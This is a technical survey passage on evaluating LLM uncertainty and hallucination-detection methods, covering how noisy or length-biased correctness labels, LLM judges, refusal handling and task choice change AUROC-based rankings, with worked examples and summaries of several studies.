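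Random labelling errors do not change the expected order of the methods, provided that α + β is below 1. In both formulas, the measured AUROC rises linearly with the true one, and the slope depends only on the labels, which are the same for every method. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reports a related result for training, that optimising AUROC on randomly corrupted labels leads to the same best scorer as optimising it on clean ones.

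Random labelling errors shrink the gap between methods. If 10% of labels are wrong (*p* = 0.1) and there are equally many right and wrong answers, scores of 0.80 and 0.76 become 0.74 and 0.71. If the model is right 90% of the time, the gap shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.02. A smaller gap needs more answers to detect, and on any one test set the errors may happen to favour the worse method. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) also points out that the best scores fall most. With 10% noise and balanced data, a perfect score drops to 0.90, while a random one stays at 0.50. If the errors fall on the most damaging answers instead of random ones, a score can shift by as much as 2*p*, here 0.20.

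### When the errors are not random

A labelling function can also be consistently wrong about certain answers, as ROUGE-L is when it marks wordy correct answers wrong. These errors affect each uncertainty method differently, depending on how it ranks the mislabelled answers, so they can change the order of methods even with unlimited data. This is especially likely when the labels and uncertainty scores share a bias, for example towards short answers.

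Ilia and Aziz looked for such effects by comparing automatic labels with human ones. They used 100 questions from TriviaQA, 200 from AmbigQA (half of them ambiguous), and four small Llama and Qwen models. They ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, first with human labels and then with each automatic labelling function. They grouped the functions by F1, which combines the share of a function's accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers it accepts.

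Replacing human labels with labelling functions lowered the scores of the best methods most. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, verbalised confidence ranked first under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Good labelling functions (an F1 above 0.7) lowered this by 0.11 on average, and middling ones by 0.22. The lowest-ranked method's AUROC fell by only 0.07 and 0.05, respectively. Random noise in the labels would also lower the best methods' scores most. Part of the drop may also be due to chance. With 100 answers, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the top method's score is probably inflated by luck, and any new set of labels will tend to lower it.

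Neither explanation fits all the results. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the sampled answers ranked last with human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. With bad labelling functions (F1 below 0.3), its AUROC was 0.29 higher on average, and it ranked close to first. Random labelling errors would have lowered its AUROC, because they pull the value towards 0.50.

A high F1 did not guarantee the right ranking either. Among labelling functions with an F1 between about 0.8 and 0.9, some reproduced the human-based ranking of methods much better than others. Two functions can have the same F1 even if one errs mostly by accepting wrong answers and the other by rejecting right ones, and these errors affect different methods. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking both the labels and whether they rank uncertainty methods as human labels do. In their experiments, about 100 human labels per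 dataset and model were enough to separate good labelling functions from bad ones. Telling apart two methods with similar AUROCs would take many more labels.

### Averaging over judges and prompts

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose labelling answers with several LLM judges and prompts, computing each method's AUROC separately for each judge, and averaging the results. To see how many judges this requires, they collected 14 verdicts on each answer and repeatedly drew random subsets of the judges. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's estimated AUROC reached 0.04, or a margin of about ±0.08. Using four judges halved this standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

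This pattern is expected because the standard deviation of an average of *n* independent draws falls with the square root of *n*, so 0.04 becomes 0.02 with four judges, 0.013 with ten and 0.011 with fourteen. The calculation doesn't account for errors that all the judges share, and ten judges from one model family may well share many. Changing the prompt affected the labels substantially, while changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a judge's replies are, had a fairly minor effect. It therefore makes sense to use extra calls on different models and prompts before repeating the same one. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since all the judge calls in the study came to about $40.

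Averaging the AUROCs is different from combining the labels first. Suppose an uncertainty method ranks four answers from most to least uncertain, and three judges label them as follows:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 0.67 |
| Judge 2 | right | wrong | right | right | 0.67 |
| Judge 3 | wrong | right | right | right | 1.00 |
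| Majority | wrong | wrong | right | right | 1.00 |

Averaging the judges' AUROCs gives 0.78, but scoring against their majority labels gives 1.00. Voting can cancel individual labelling errors before the AUROC is computed. If three judges each mislabel 10% of answers, independently, their majority label is wrong only 2.8% of the time. On balanced data, a true AUROC of 0.80 then falls to 0.78 with majority labels, compared with 0.74 with one judge's labels. Averaging the judges' AUROCs makes the estimate more stable, but its expected value stays at 0.74 however many judges are used.

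The advantage of averaging is that it keeps a separate result for each judge, so readers can see whether one method leads with all of them or only with some. A paper can report both the average and the result for majority labels from the same judge labels. If the two results rank the methods differently, the comparison depends on the labels.

Disagreement between judges can also reveal faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious problems in most of them. One asks what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are types of, with the reference answer "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "(Wild) cat". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year". Researchers can remove such questions, but they should do so before looking at the uncertainty scores and report how many they removed. Judges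 may also disagree about questions that are merely difficult, and removing those would make the test easier.

### Tasks that a program can check

Some tasks need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems in which a solution counts as right only if it passes every unit test (a small program that runs the code and checks the result). They also used COLLIE, in which the model must write text that meets formal constraints, such as a required number of words, which a program can check whatever the text is about.

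To test LLM judges, the researchers had them label the same COLLIE texts and compared the resulting rankings of methods with those from the exact check. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings that correlated with the exact ones. Many texts can satisfy the constraints, so a judge that looks for the same meaning as the reference text will reject valid answers. This task is unusually hard to judge, so the result doesn't show that judges fail on short factual questions.

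Amit and colleagues extend exact checking to long answers with SALT, a benchmark they presented in July 2026. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a program and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement. A program generates each problem together with its only correct answer, so researchers can keep creating problems that no model has seen. The benchmark labels each small unit of an answer, such as one number in a matrix, as correct or incorrect. If the correct number is 135, 13 and −135 are both incorrect.

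Even here, the labels depend on how the units are matched. SALT compares them by position. If the correct sequence is T-G-C-A-T and the model leaves out the first letter, it writes G-C-A-T, and all four letters count as wrong. Amit and colleagues also tried a matching algorithm that allows for gaps, which raised the measured precision, particularly on logic problems. They kept position-based matching for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error. The choice determines whether an uncertainty method is penalised for high confidence in the letters after an omission.

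Exact labels remove the noise, but the tasks differ from those in which hallucinations usually matter. For example, a model may lose its place in a DNA sequence rather than invent a fact. On SALT, scores based on token probabilities significantly outperformed verbalised confidence, but verbalised confidence was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA in Ilia and Aziz's human-labelled test. Amit and colleagues compared SALT's ranking of confidence scores with the rankings from two other benchmarks. With whole lines as units, the rank correlation for AUROC was 0.68 with AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but agreement with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro was weak. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the task.

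Program-checked tasks are therefore better used alongside factual questions than in place of them. If a method performs best on both, noisy labels are probably not the only reason. If it performs best only on factual questions, the reason could be either the labels or the task. Unit tests can also mislabel answers, since a faulty program may pass every test.

### How should refusals count?

A reply such as "I don't know" makes no claim, but most labelling functions still label it right or wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues took a prompt from earlier work in which the judge checks whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. A judge following this prompt will label such a reply wrong, as will exact match and ROUGE.

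The way refusals are labelled can have a large effect on a method's AUROC. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 refusals, and an uncertainty method assigns a high score to replies containing "I don't know" and the same low score to all others. Its AUROC is 0.63 if refusals count as wrong, 0.43 if they count as right and 0.50 if the experimenter removes them. Only the last figure fairly describes this method, which cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Sequence probability may have the opposite problem. If a model always refuses in the same words, those words can have a high probability, which lowers the method's AUROC when refusals count as wrong, even though the reply is harmless.

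For ordinary questions, it is best to separate refusals from answers before ranking, because a model that refuses has already withheld its answer. The experimenter should still report the number of refusals and include them in the total when computing coverage. In the example, returning all 90 answers gives 90% coverage, not 100%. If the total left out refusals, a model that refuses every difficult question would seem to answer everything with high accuracy.

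The answer "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" contains a claim, so its label should depend on whether 1987 is correct. Such answers can make an uncertainty score look better than it is, so the experimenter should also report results without them.

If a question has no answer, refusing is the correct response. Agnimo and colleagues applied this rule to questions about nonexistent things. Ielanskyi and colleagues gave the 5,945 unanswerable questions in SQuAD no correctness label, and used them to test whether uncertainty is higher when a question has no answer. Either approach is reasonable, but they measure different things. A dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions needs a separate labelling rule for each kind. Results for the two kinds should also be reported separately, since a method might do well on the mixed dataset only by recognising which questions have no answer.

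## Can answer length or another shared bias produce a false ranking?

Sequence probability and ROUGE-L both tend to penalise long answers. If an experimenter uses ROUGE-L labels to test sequence probability, the two will partly agree because of answer length rather than correctness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call this a mutual bias and show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that it can raise or lower a method's AUROC regardless of test set size.

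### A small example

Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness. A word-overlap labelling function labels the short answers correctly but marks every long answer wrong:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Really right | 25, labelled right | 25, labelled wrong |
| Really wrong | 25, labelled wrong | 25, labelled wrong |

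An experimenter uses these labels to compare answer length with a detector that is unaffected by length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. All 25 answers labelled right are short, while 50 of the 75 labelled wrong are long. Across all pairs of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong, length ranks two-thirds correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUROC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.83. Two-thirds of the pairs contain an answer that is actually wrong, and the detector ranks 80% of these correctly. In the remaining third, both answers are actually right, so the detector's ranking matches the labels half the time. Its AUROC is 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.70.

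The worthless score, length, gets 0.83 and the detector gets 0.70, when they should get 0.50 and 0.80. If the labelling function had instead mislabelled 25 right answers at random, the detector would still get 0.70, but length would get 0.50, so the ranking would be correct. More data would not fix the ranking, because with 100,000 answers in the same proportions, length would still get 0.83, with a narrower confidence interval around that wrong value.

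The bias can also make a method look worse than it is. A score that rates short answers as more uncertain would get 0.17 here, although it is no worse than length.

### How the proof works

In any pair of answers that AUROC compares, either label can be mistaken, so there are four possible combinations of true correctness. Santilli and colleagues write the measured AUROC as a sum over these combinations, in which each term is

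(share of pairs with this combination) × (probability that the answer labelled wrong has the higher uncertainty score)

If label errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score among answers with the same true correctness, this sum reduces to the formula for random label errors, and the expected order of methods stays the same.

If the errors are related to the score, the probabilities in the sum change. In the example, both answers are actually right in a third of the pairs. Ranking by length would match the labels in half of these pairs if the errors were unrelated to length, but it matches in all of them because the mislabelled answer is always the long one. In the other two-thirds, it matches with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.50, because the answer labelled right is always short. The sum is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.83, which does not depend on the number of answers.

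The measured AUROC is too high if confident answers are more likely to be mislabelled as right and uncertain ones as wrong, and too low if the reverse is true. Santilli and colleagues say that any mutual bias skews the ranking of methods, but their derivation supports a slightly weaker claim. A shared bias shifts each method's AUROC by an amount that depends on the method, and two methods change order only if their shifts differ by more than the true gap between them.

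### What happens when only the labels change

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods, including sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and trained probes. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, SimpleQA and NQ-Open, which contains questions that people typed into Google. Four instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Even correct answers in this form are usually much longer than the reference answers.

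The researchers changed only the labelling function. They tried seven, of which three used word overlap, two used embedding similarity, one was AlignScore, and one was an LLM judge (the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5). The ranking of the methods changed with the labels, and sequence probability, perplexity and the probes shifted substantially. Answer length, in tokens or characters, was a competitive score under word-overlap and embedding labels but ranked last under AlignScore and the judge.

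To decide which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had people check 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, with four annotators per answer. The judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in the right order. Extra words cannot lower recall, but this means "Jon Fosse or Haruki Murakami" would be accepted whichever name was correct. The ranking of uncertainty methods varied less across these three labelling functions than across the others.

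The human labels also show the length bias directly. Among answers that all four annotators agreed on, ROUGE-L gave higher scores to short ones, while AlignScore separated right from wrong answers regardless of length. These annotations cover only one of the four models, and the researchers used them to check the labelling functions, not to rank the uncertainty methods.

Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias inflated the results for sequence probability in the first LM-Polygraph study (2023), which used ROUGE-L. Sequence probability also did well on question answering in the later LM-Polygraph benchmark, but Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore and accuracy there, so the same objection does not apply to those results.

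### ROUGE labels against a judge's labels

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, using about 3,600 to 4,150 questions from each. They labelled the answers first with ROUGE-L and a threshold of 0.3, then with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For Mistral on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, the AUROC values were:

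| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ, and eRank measures how many directions hidden states spread over. Answer length ranks first in the table with ROUGE labels but second to last with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy is second to last with ROUGE labels and first with the judge's.

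Janiak and colleagues describe perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the higher one, the drop is 31%. A random score gets 0.50, so a more informative measure is perplexity's lead over chance, which fell by about three-quarters.

At least one set of labels must have errors that are related to the scores. Random label errors would shrink every method's distance from 0.50 by the same proportion, but in the table, switching to the judge's labels leaves length with 31% of its distance and semantic entropy with 68%.

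Most of the evidence suggests that the problem lies with ROUGE. Mistral's accuracy on these questions was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, so ROUGE rejected at least four in five of the answers the judge accepted. Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's most common error was rejecting correct but wordy answers. In one of their examples, a full sentence saying that Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* was published in 1813 scores only about 0.15 against the reference "1813".

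They also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding information. The extra length alone made detection look better, raising the AUROC on NQ-Open with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

The effect was much weaker for Llama. Without example answers in the prompt, perplexity's mean AUROC over the three datasets was 0.715 with ROUGE labels and 0.725 with the judge's. Adding five short example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap between the two labels when length was used as the score. For Llama, length's mean AUROC was 0.790 with ROUGE labels and 0.643 with the judge's without examples, and 0.692 and 0.671 with them. For Mistral, a large gap remained even with examples, with 0.865 for ROUGE labels and 0.693 for the judge's.

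The perplexity figures for Mistral should be treated with caution. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with length, so it tended to rate long answers as less uncertain. It should therefore do badly with labels that count long answers as wrong, yet its AUROC was 0.852. No AUROC in the paper is below 0.50, even for very weak scores, so the researchers may have reversed any score whose AUROC fell below 0.50. If so, withholding the answers with the highest perplexity would have given an AUROC of 0.148.

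Janiak and colleagues selected 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers on which the judge and ROUGE gave conflicting labels, and three annotators checked them. The annotators' agreement was 0.723 with the judge and 0.142 with ROUGE. People therefore usually sided with the judge in these conflicts, but the figures don't measure how often either label is right across all answers.

### Does length still work with better labels?

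Janiak and colleagues also found that length was a useful score with the judge's labels. They tried the length of the answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. With example answers in the prompt, the mean AUROC values over the three datasets were:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
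| Standard deviation of the lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

At least one length score beats Eigenscore on each model, but none beats the best method, which is perplexity for Llama and semantic entropy for Mistral. The standard deviation is the best length score for Llama and the worst for Mistral.

This looks inconsistent with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last under a judge. One possible reason is that they asked for single-sentence answers, which leave less room for length to vary. Another is that Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer, and Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt contained examples. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 11 of the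 3,842 TriviaQA questions and answer length still had an AUROC of 0.729 there.

RAGTruth provides clearer evidence of a real link between length and hallucination, because its human labels do not depend on a short reference. Agnimo and colleagues sorted the responses into five equal groups by length. For Llama 2 13B, the share containing a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Across all of this model's responses, length had an AUROC of 0.75. The best of the 46 uncertainty scores, which uses attention weights, reached 0.69.

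If a single unsupported passage makes a whole response count as hallucinated, we would expect longer responses to count as hallucinated more often, even when the model is equally reliable per claim. For example, if each claim had an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, 26% of responses with six claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 85% of those with 37 claims. The mix of tasks in RAGTruth may also contribute, since hallucination rates differ between tasks and length may partly indicate the task.

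Within each fifth of responses by length, the AUROC of length averaged only 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.75 overall. The overall figure can come almost entirely from differences between the fifths. If the hallucination rate rose in even steps from 27% to 85% across them, knowing only which fifth a response belonged to would give an AUROC of about 0.74. Length is a very poor guide to which of two similarly long responses contains a hallucination.

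Whether that is useful depends on the application. A system that withholds its longest responses would return fewer responses with hallucinations, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a detailed summary, because it would withhold detailed summaries.

Other scores can depend on length in the same way. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.63 over all of Llama 2 13B's responses, but was near or below chance within the fifths. For Mistral 7B, its overall AUROC was 0.76, and both sequence probability and CCP stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 within the fifths. Sequence probability therefore detects something beyond length for Mistral, but apparently very little for Llama.

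### Biases other than length

Any property of a question or answer can cause the same problem if it affects both the uncertainty score and the label errors. Santilli and colleagues give rare words as an example. A model may assign a low probability to an unusual but correct word, which is also less likely to appear in the reference answer. The answer would then score low on both sequence probability and ROUGE.

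An LLM judge can share a bias with the method it is used to test, especially if the same model plays both roles. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Murakami won the Nobel Prize. It may give this answer a high P(True) score and then, as the judge, accept it despite the reference. The evaluation would then reward P(True) for giving a wrong answer a high score. Santilli and colleagues think that judges make too few errors for this to matter much, but the risk is greater when the judge receives no reference. Even a different judge might be influenced by the same wording or style as a method based on verbalised confidence.

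AlignScore has a possible connection with the entailment-based methods. Its training data includes examples for judging entailment, which is also what the entailment models inside the degree matrix, EigV and eccentricity do. The translation results in LM-Polygraph are a good place to look for an effect, because Vashurin and colleagues tested each of these methods in two versions. One measures the similarity of sampled answers with an entailment model, and the other uses Jaccard similarity, the share of words that two answers have in common. For the degree matrix with Mistral, the PRR values were:

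| Similarity measure | French, COMET | French, AlignScore | German, COMET | German, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Entailment | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In all 12 comparisons, which cover three methods, two languages and two models, using entailment instead of Jaccard similarity raises the PRR when AlignScore is the translation-quality metric and lowers it when COMET is. Across all uncertainty methods, those based on entailment clearly perform best under AlignScore, while no method clearly performs best under COMET.

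A shared bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove there is one. AlignScore and entailment models may both be better at recognising changes in meaning, in which case the entailment-based methods' lead is real. COMET could also be biased towards scores based on wording. Human ratings of the same translations would help decide between these explanations. Until then, a lead for an entailment-based method under AlignScore alone is weak evidence that the method is better. AlignScore showed no length bias in Santilli and colleagues' test, but it could still share another bias with entailment-based methods.

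### Controls for shared bias

The simplest control is to test token count as an uncertainty score against every set of labels. If length does well with ROUGE labels but poorly with human ones, the ROUGE result is mostly an artefact. If it does well with both, the link between length and correctness is probably real, and a new method has to beat length to show that it detects anything more. An AUROC far below 0.50 is also a warning, because labels that favour long answers would raise the AUROC of any score that rates short answers as uncertain and lower it for any score that rates long ones as uncertain.

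The next control is to compute AUROC or PRR within groups of answers of similar length and average the results. In the 100-answer example, this control exposes the problem. Among the short answers, the detector gets its true AUROC of 0.80, and answer length, used as a score, gets 0.50. Among the long answers, AUROC cannot be computed because the labelling function marked every one wrong.

Splitting the answers into five groups by length makes each estimate less precise. If 10% of 2,000 answers are wrong, each group contains about 40 wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over the five groups reduces the standard error to about 0.02. The AUROC for all answers together should still appear next to the average, because grouping by length also removes any real link between length and errors.

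Neither control detects a bias unrelated to length, so a comparison also needs a second kind of label. ROUGE-1 is a poor check on ROUGE-L because both give wordy answers low scores. An LLM judge, human annotators or, where possible, a program that checks answers are more likely to make errors that differ from ROUGE-L's. Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model, which was sensible because two of the three models they tested were also from the Llama family. On long factual answers, the Qwen judge found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers in much the same order, so the results for the uncertainty scores hardly changed. Two LLM judges can still both favor a certain style, which only human labels would reveal.

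An experimenter with two sets of labels can check whether switching between them changes every method's distance from 0.50 by about the same proportion, as it would if the labeling errors were random. If some methods change much more than others, and the differences are too large to be chance, at least one set of labels shares a bias with some of the scores. Human labels on a sample of answers can then show which set is biased.

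That sample should be random, or the experimenter should correct for how it was chosen. Suppose two labelling functions conflict on 20% of answers, and annotators check 100 conflicts and 100 agreements. If the judge is right in 80% of the conflicts and 95% of the agreements, its accuracy is about 88% in the sample but 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 95% = 92% over all answers.

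## Which tasks and models should a comparison cover?

A score that passes these controls on one dataset may still fail on another dataset or with another model. Nobody can test every combination, so an experimenter needs to know what each kind of task measures and which results tend to carry over.

### What each kind of task measures

Only some of the common test tasks measure hallucination. The others measure whether an answer is good, which is related but not the same.

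| Task | What counts as an error | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | An answer that does not match the reference | Hallucination, if the model had a chance to learn the fact |
| Multiple choice | The wrong option | General accuracy |
| Mathematics | The wrong final number | General accuracy |
| Translation | A low quality score | General quality |
| Summarisation | A low quality score, or a passage that the source does not support | General quality with the first label, hallucination with the second |
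| Answers tied to a supplied text | A passage that the text contradicts or does not support | Hallucination |
| Long answers split into claims | A claim that the evidence does not support | Hallucination, claim by claim |
| Questions about nonexistent things | Failure to reject the premise | Hallucination, indirectly |

Short factual questions test recall. HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, draws such questions from Wikipedia pages because most training data probably includes those pages, so a wrong answer conflicts with something the model could have learned. Agnimo and colleagues point out that researchers generally haven't established that training data includes the source material for older question sets such as TriviaQA.

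Multiple-choice questions avoid differences in wording, but they reward guessing. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40, with four options each. On average, ten guesses will be right. A score that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would have an AUROC of only 0.93, because it would assign the ten correct guesses the same uncertainty as the 30 wrong ones.

Most errors on mathematics problems are slips in calculation or reasoning, which few people would call hallucinations. But the correctness labels are reliable and the answers take several steps, so these problems are a useful addition to factual questions.

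Translation, summarization and questions about a supplied text measure hallucination only if the labels mark unsupported content. A clumsy translation gets a low quality score even if it adds nothing to the source, and so does a summary that leaves out the main point. In CoQA, an answer can count as wrong because it is incomplete, whereas in RAGTruth only conflicting or unsupported passages count as errors.

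### How 46 scores did on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 uncertainty scores on RAGTruth and three HalluLens tasks: short questions (PreciseWikiQA), long answers (LongWiki) and questions about nonexistent things (NonExistentRefusal). The models were instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B v0.2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Each model answered 2,000 test questions per HalluLens task, and RAGTruth supplied 1,959 existing responses from each model. All the sampling methods used the same ten samples. Llama 3.1 70B judged the HalluLens answers.

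For the long answers, a language model split each response into claims, and the judge checked every claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The quality score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a response that scored below 0.5 counted as an error for AUROC.

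This label depends on how much detail a response contains as well as on whether its claims are true. A response with ten claims, all correct, has a recall of 0.31 and a quality score of 0.48, so it counts as an error. A response with 24 supported claims and 36 unsupported ones scores 0.52 and counts as good. Llama 2 13B had the highest mean precision of the three models, 0.42, but generated only 19 claims per response and had a mean quality score of 0.31. Llama 2 7B had a lower mean precision, 0.37, but generated 35 claims per response and had a higher mean quality score, 0.38.

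The table gives the AUROC of selected scores, averaged over the three models. The degree matrix appears in two versions: one measures the similarity of two samples by the probability of entailment, and the other by one minus the probability of contradiction. AttentionScore is computed from the model's attention weights.

| Score | RAGTruth | Short questions | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
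| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CoCoA, with sequence probability | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Degree matrix, contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
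| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The entailment-based degree matrix is among the best scores on short questions but does worse than random on RAGTruth, where its AUROC on Mistral's responses was 0.29, compared with 0.76 for sequence probability. This may be because it ignores the labelled response and measures only how much new samples agree. The mix of tasks may also contribute. If sampled texts written from the same structured data agree more than sampled summaries do, the degree matrix will rate the structured-data texts as less uncertain, even though they contain hallucinations more often. Results within each RAGTruth task would show whether the mix contributes.

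Agnimo and colleagues measured how far the ranking of scores carries over with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If three methods rank A, B, C on one task and A, C, B on another, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is 0.33. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

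| What changed | Mean τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Task, with the model fixed | 0.09 to 0.13 | About 55% |
| Model, on long answers | 0.71 | 86% |
| Model, on short questions | 0.66 | 83% |
| Model, on RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| Model, on nonexistent things | 0.30 | 65% |

A score that beats another on one task is therefore barely more likely than not to beat it on a different task. Switching metrics changed the rankings much less. The rank correlation between AUROC and whole-curve PRR results was at least 0.91 for every combination of task and model.

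Some of the disagreement must be noise. Kendall's τ counts a reversal between two almost equal scores as much as one between the best and the worst. When asked about nonexistent things, Llama 2 7B rejected the premise in only 72 of its 2,000 answers, so many of its AUROC values have a standard deviation of about 0.04, enough to reorder similar methods. The degree matrix's drop from 0.75 to 0.43 is far too large for noise to explain. The study still can't show which feature of a task matters most, because the tasks differ in their labels, the length of their answers and the source of those answers all at once.

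The weakest methods ranked more consistently across tasks and models than the strongest. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, perhaps because hallucinated answers need not have unusual hidden states. CCP and CoCoA best combined a high average with a stable rank. Their scores correlate closely with sequence probability (0.78 or more), so the three methods' good results are not independent evidence.

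Results on questions about nonexistent things need to be interpreted separately, because a rule that recognised refusals would reproduce the labels without measuring uncertainty. For Llama 2 13B, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.87, while perplexity had an AUROC of 0.25, far worse than random. For Mistral, perplexity reached 0.55. A high AUROC on this task may therefore show only that refusals are short or predictably worded.

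The study's main limitation is its models, which date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters. They were wrong on 86% to 93% of the short questions they answered, and accepted the false premise in 83% to 96% of cases. Only RAGTruth has human labels. The study is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a ranking from one task holds on another, but weak evidence about which score would do best with a current model.

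### Do the results carry over to newer models?

The dependence on the task does. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on three sets of questions about supplied texts: CoQA, NewsQA (news articles) and emrQA (patient records). Two of their baselines were LogTokU, which treats the model's raw token scores as evidence, and self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from being equal. On the larger models, the areas under the accuracy–rejection curve were:

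| Model | CoQA, LogTokU | CoQA, self-certainty | emrQA, LogTokU | emrQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.430 | 0.558 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.671 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.704 | 0.627 | 0.514 | 0.705 |

With all four models, LogTokU leads on CoQA and self-certainty leads on emrQA. Both tasks involve answering questions about a supplied text, so the leading method can change with the subject, even within one kind of task.

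Results also vary by model. On NewsQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 with Gemma 4 4B but 0.76 with Qwen3.5 4B. Phillips and colleagues also found that the usefulness of entropy-based methods depends heavily on the model, because some models produce hallucinations with low entropy.

Zhu and colleagues' results cannot show whether the older baselines keep their rankings. They proposed a new score based on the size of the raw token scores and compared it with six others, but not with sequence probability, perplexity or answer length. On the larger models, they kept only LogTokU and self-certainty as baselines.

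The best method can depend on the choice of questions, even when the model stays the same. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on Llama 3.1 8B in four settings with different sources of uncertainty. In the simplest setting, semantic density, which compares an answer with sampled ones by meaning and probability, led with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.796 for sequence probability. When the test combined all the sources, EigV, another sampling method, led with 0.788, compared with 0.764 for sequence probability. A comparison limited to the simplest setting would have overestimated the benefit of sampling.

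Some methods may improve as models grow. Ou and colleagues tested two small models from each of two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. Averaged over ranking metrics and datasets, verbalised confidence and P(True) did about 10% better with the larger model in each family. Both methods also did better with Qwen3 than with Llama 3.2, by 16% and 12% respectively. A poor result for either method on an old model is therefore weak evidence about a new one. But the four models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the trend can't be extended to models many times larger.

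We can expect rankings of uncertainty methods to keep changing between tasks and models, so we can't assume that any particular ranking from a small open model will hold on a large commercial one.

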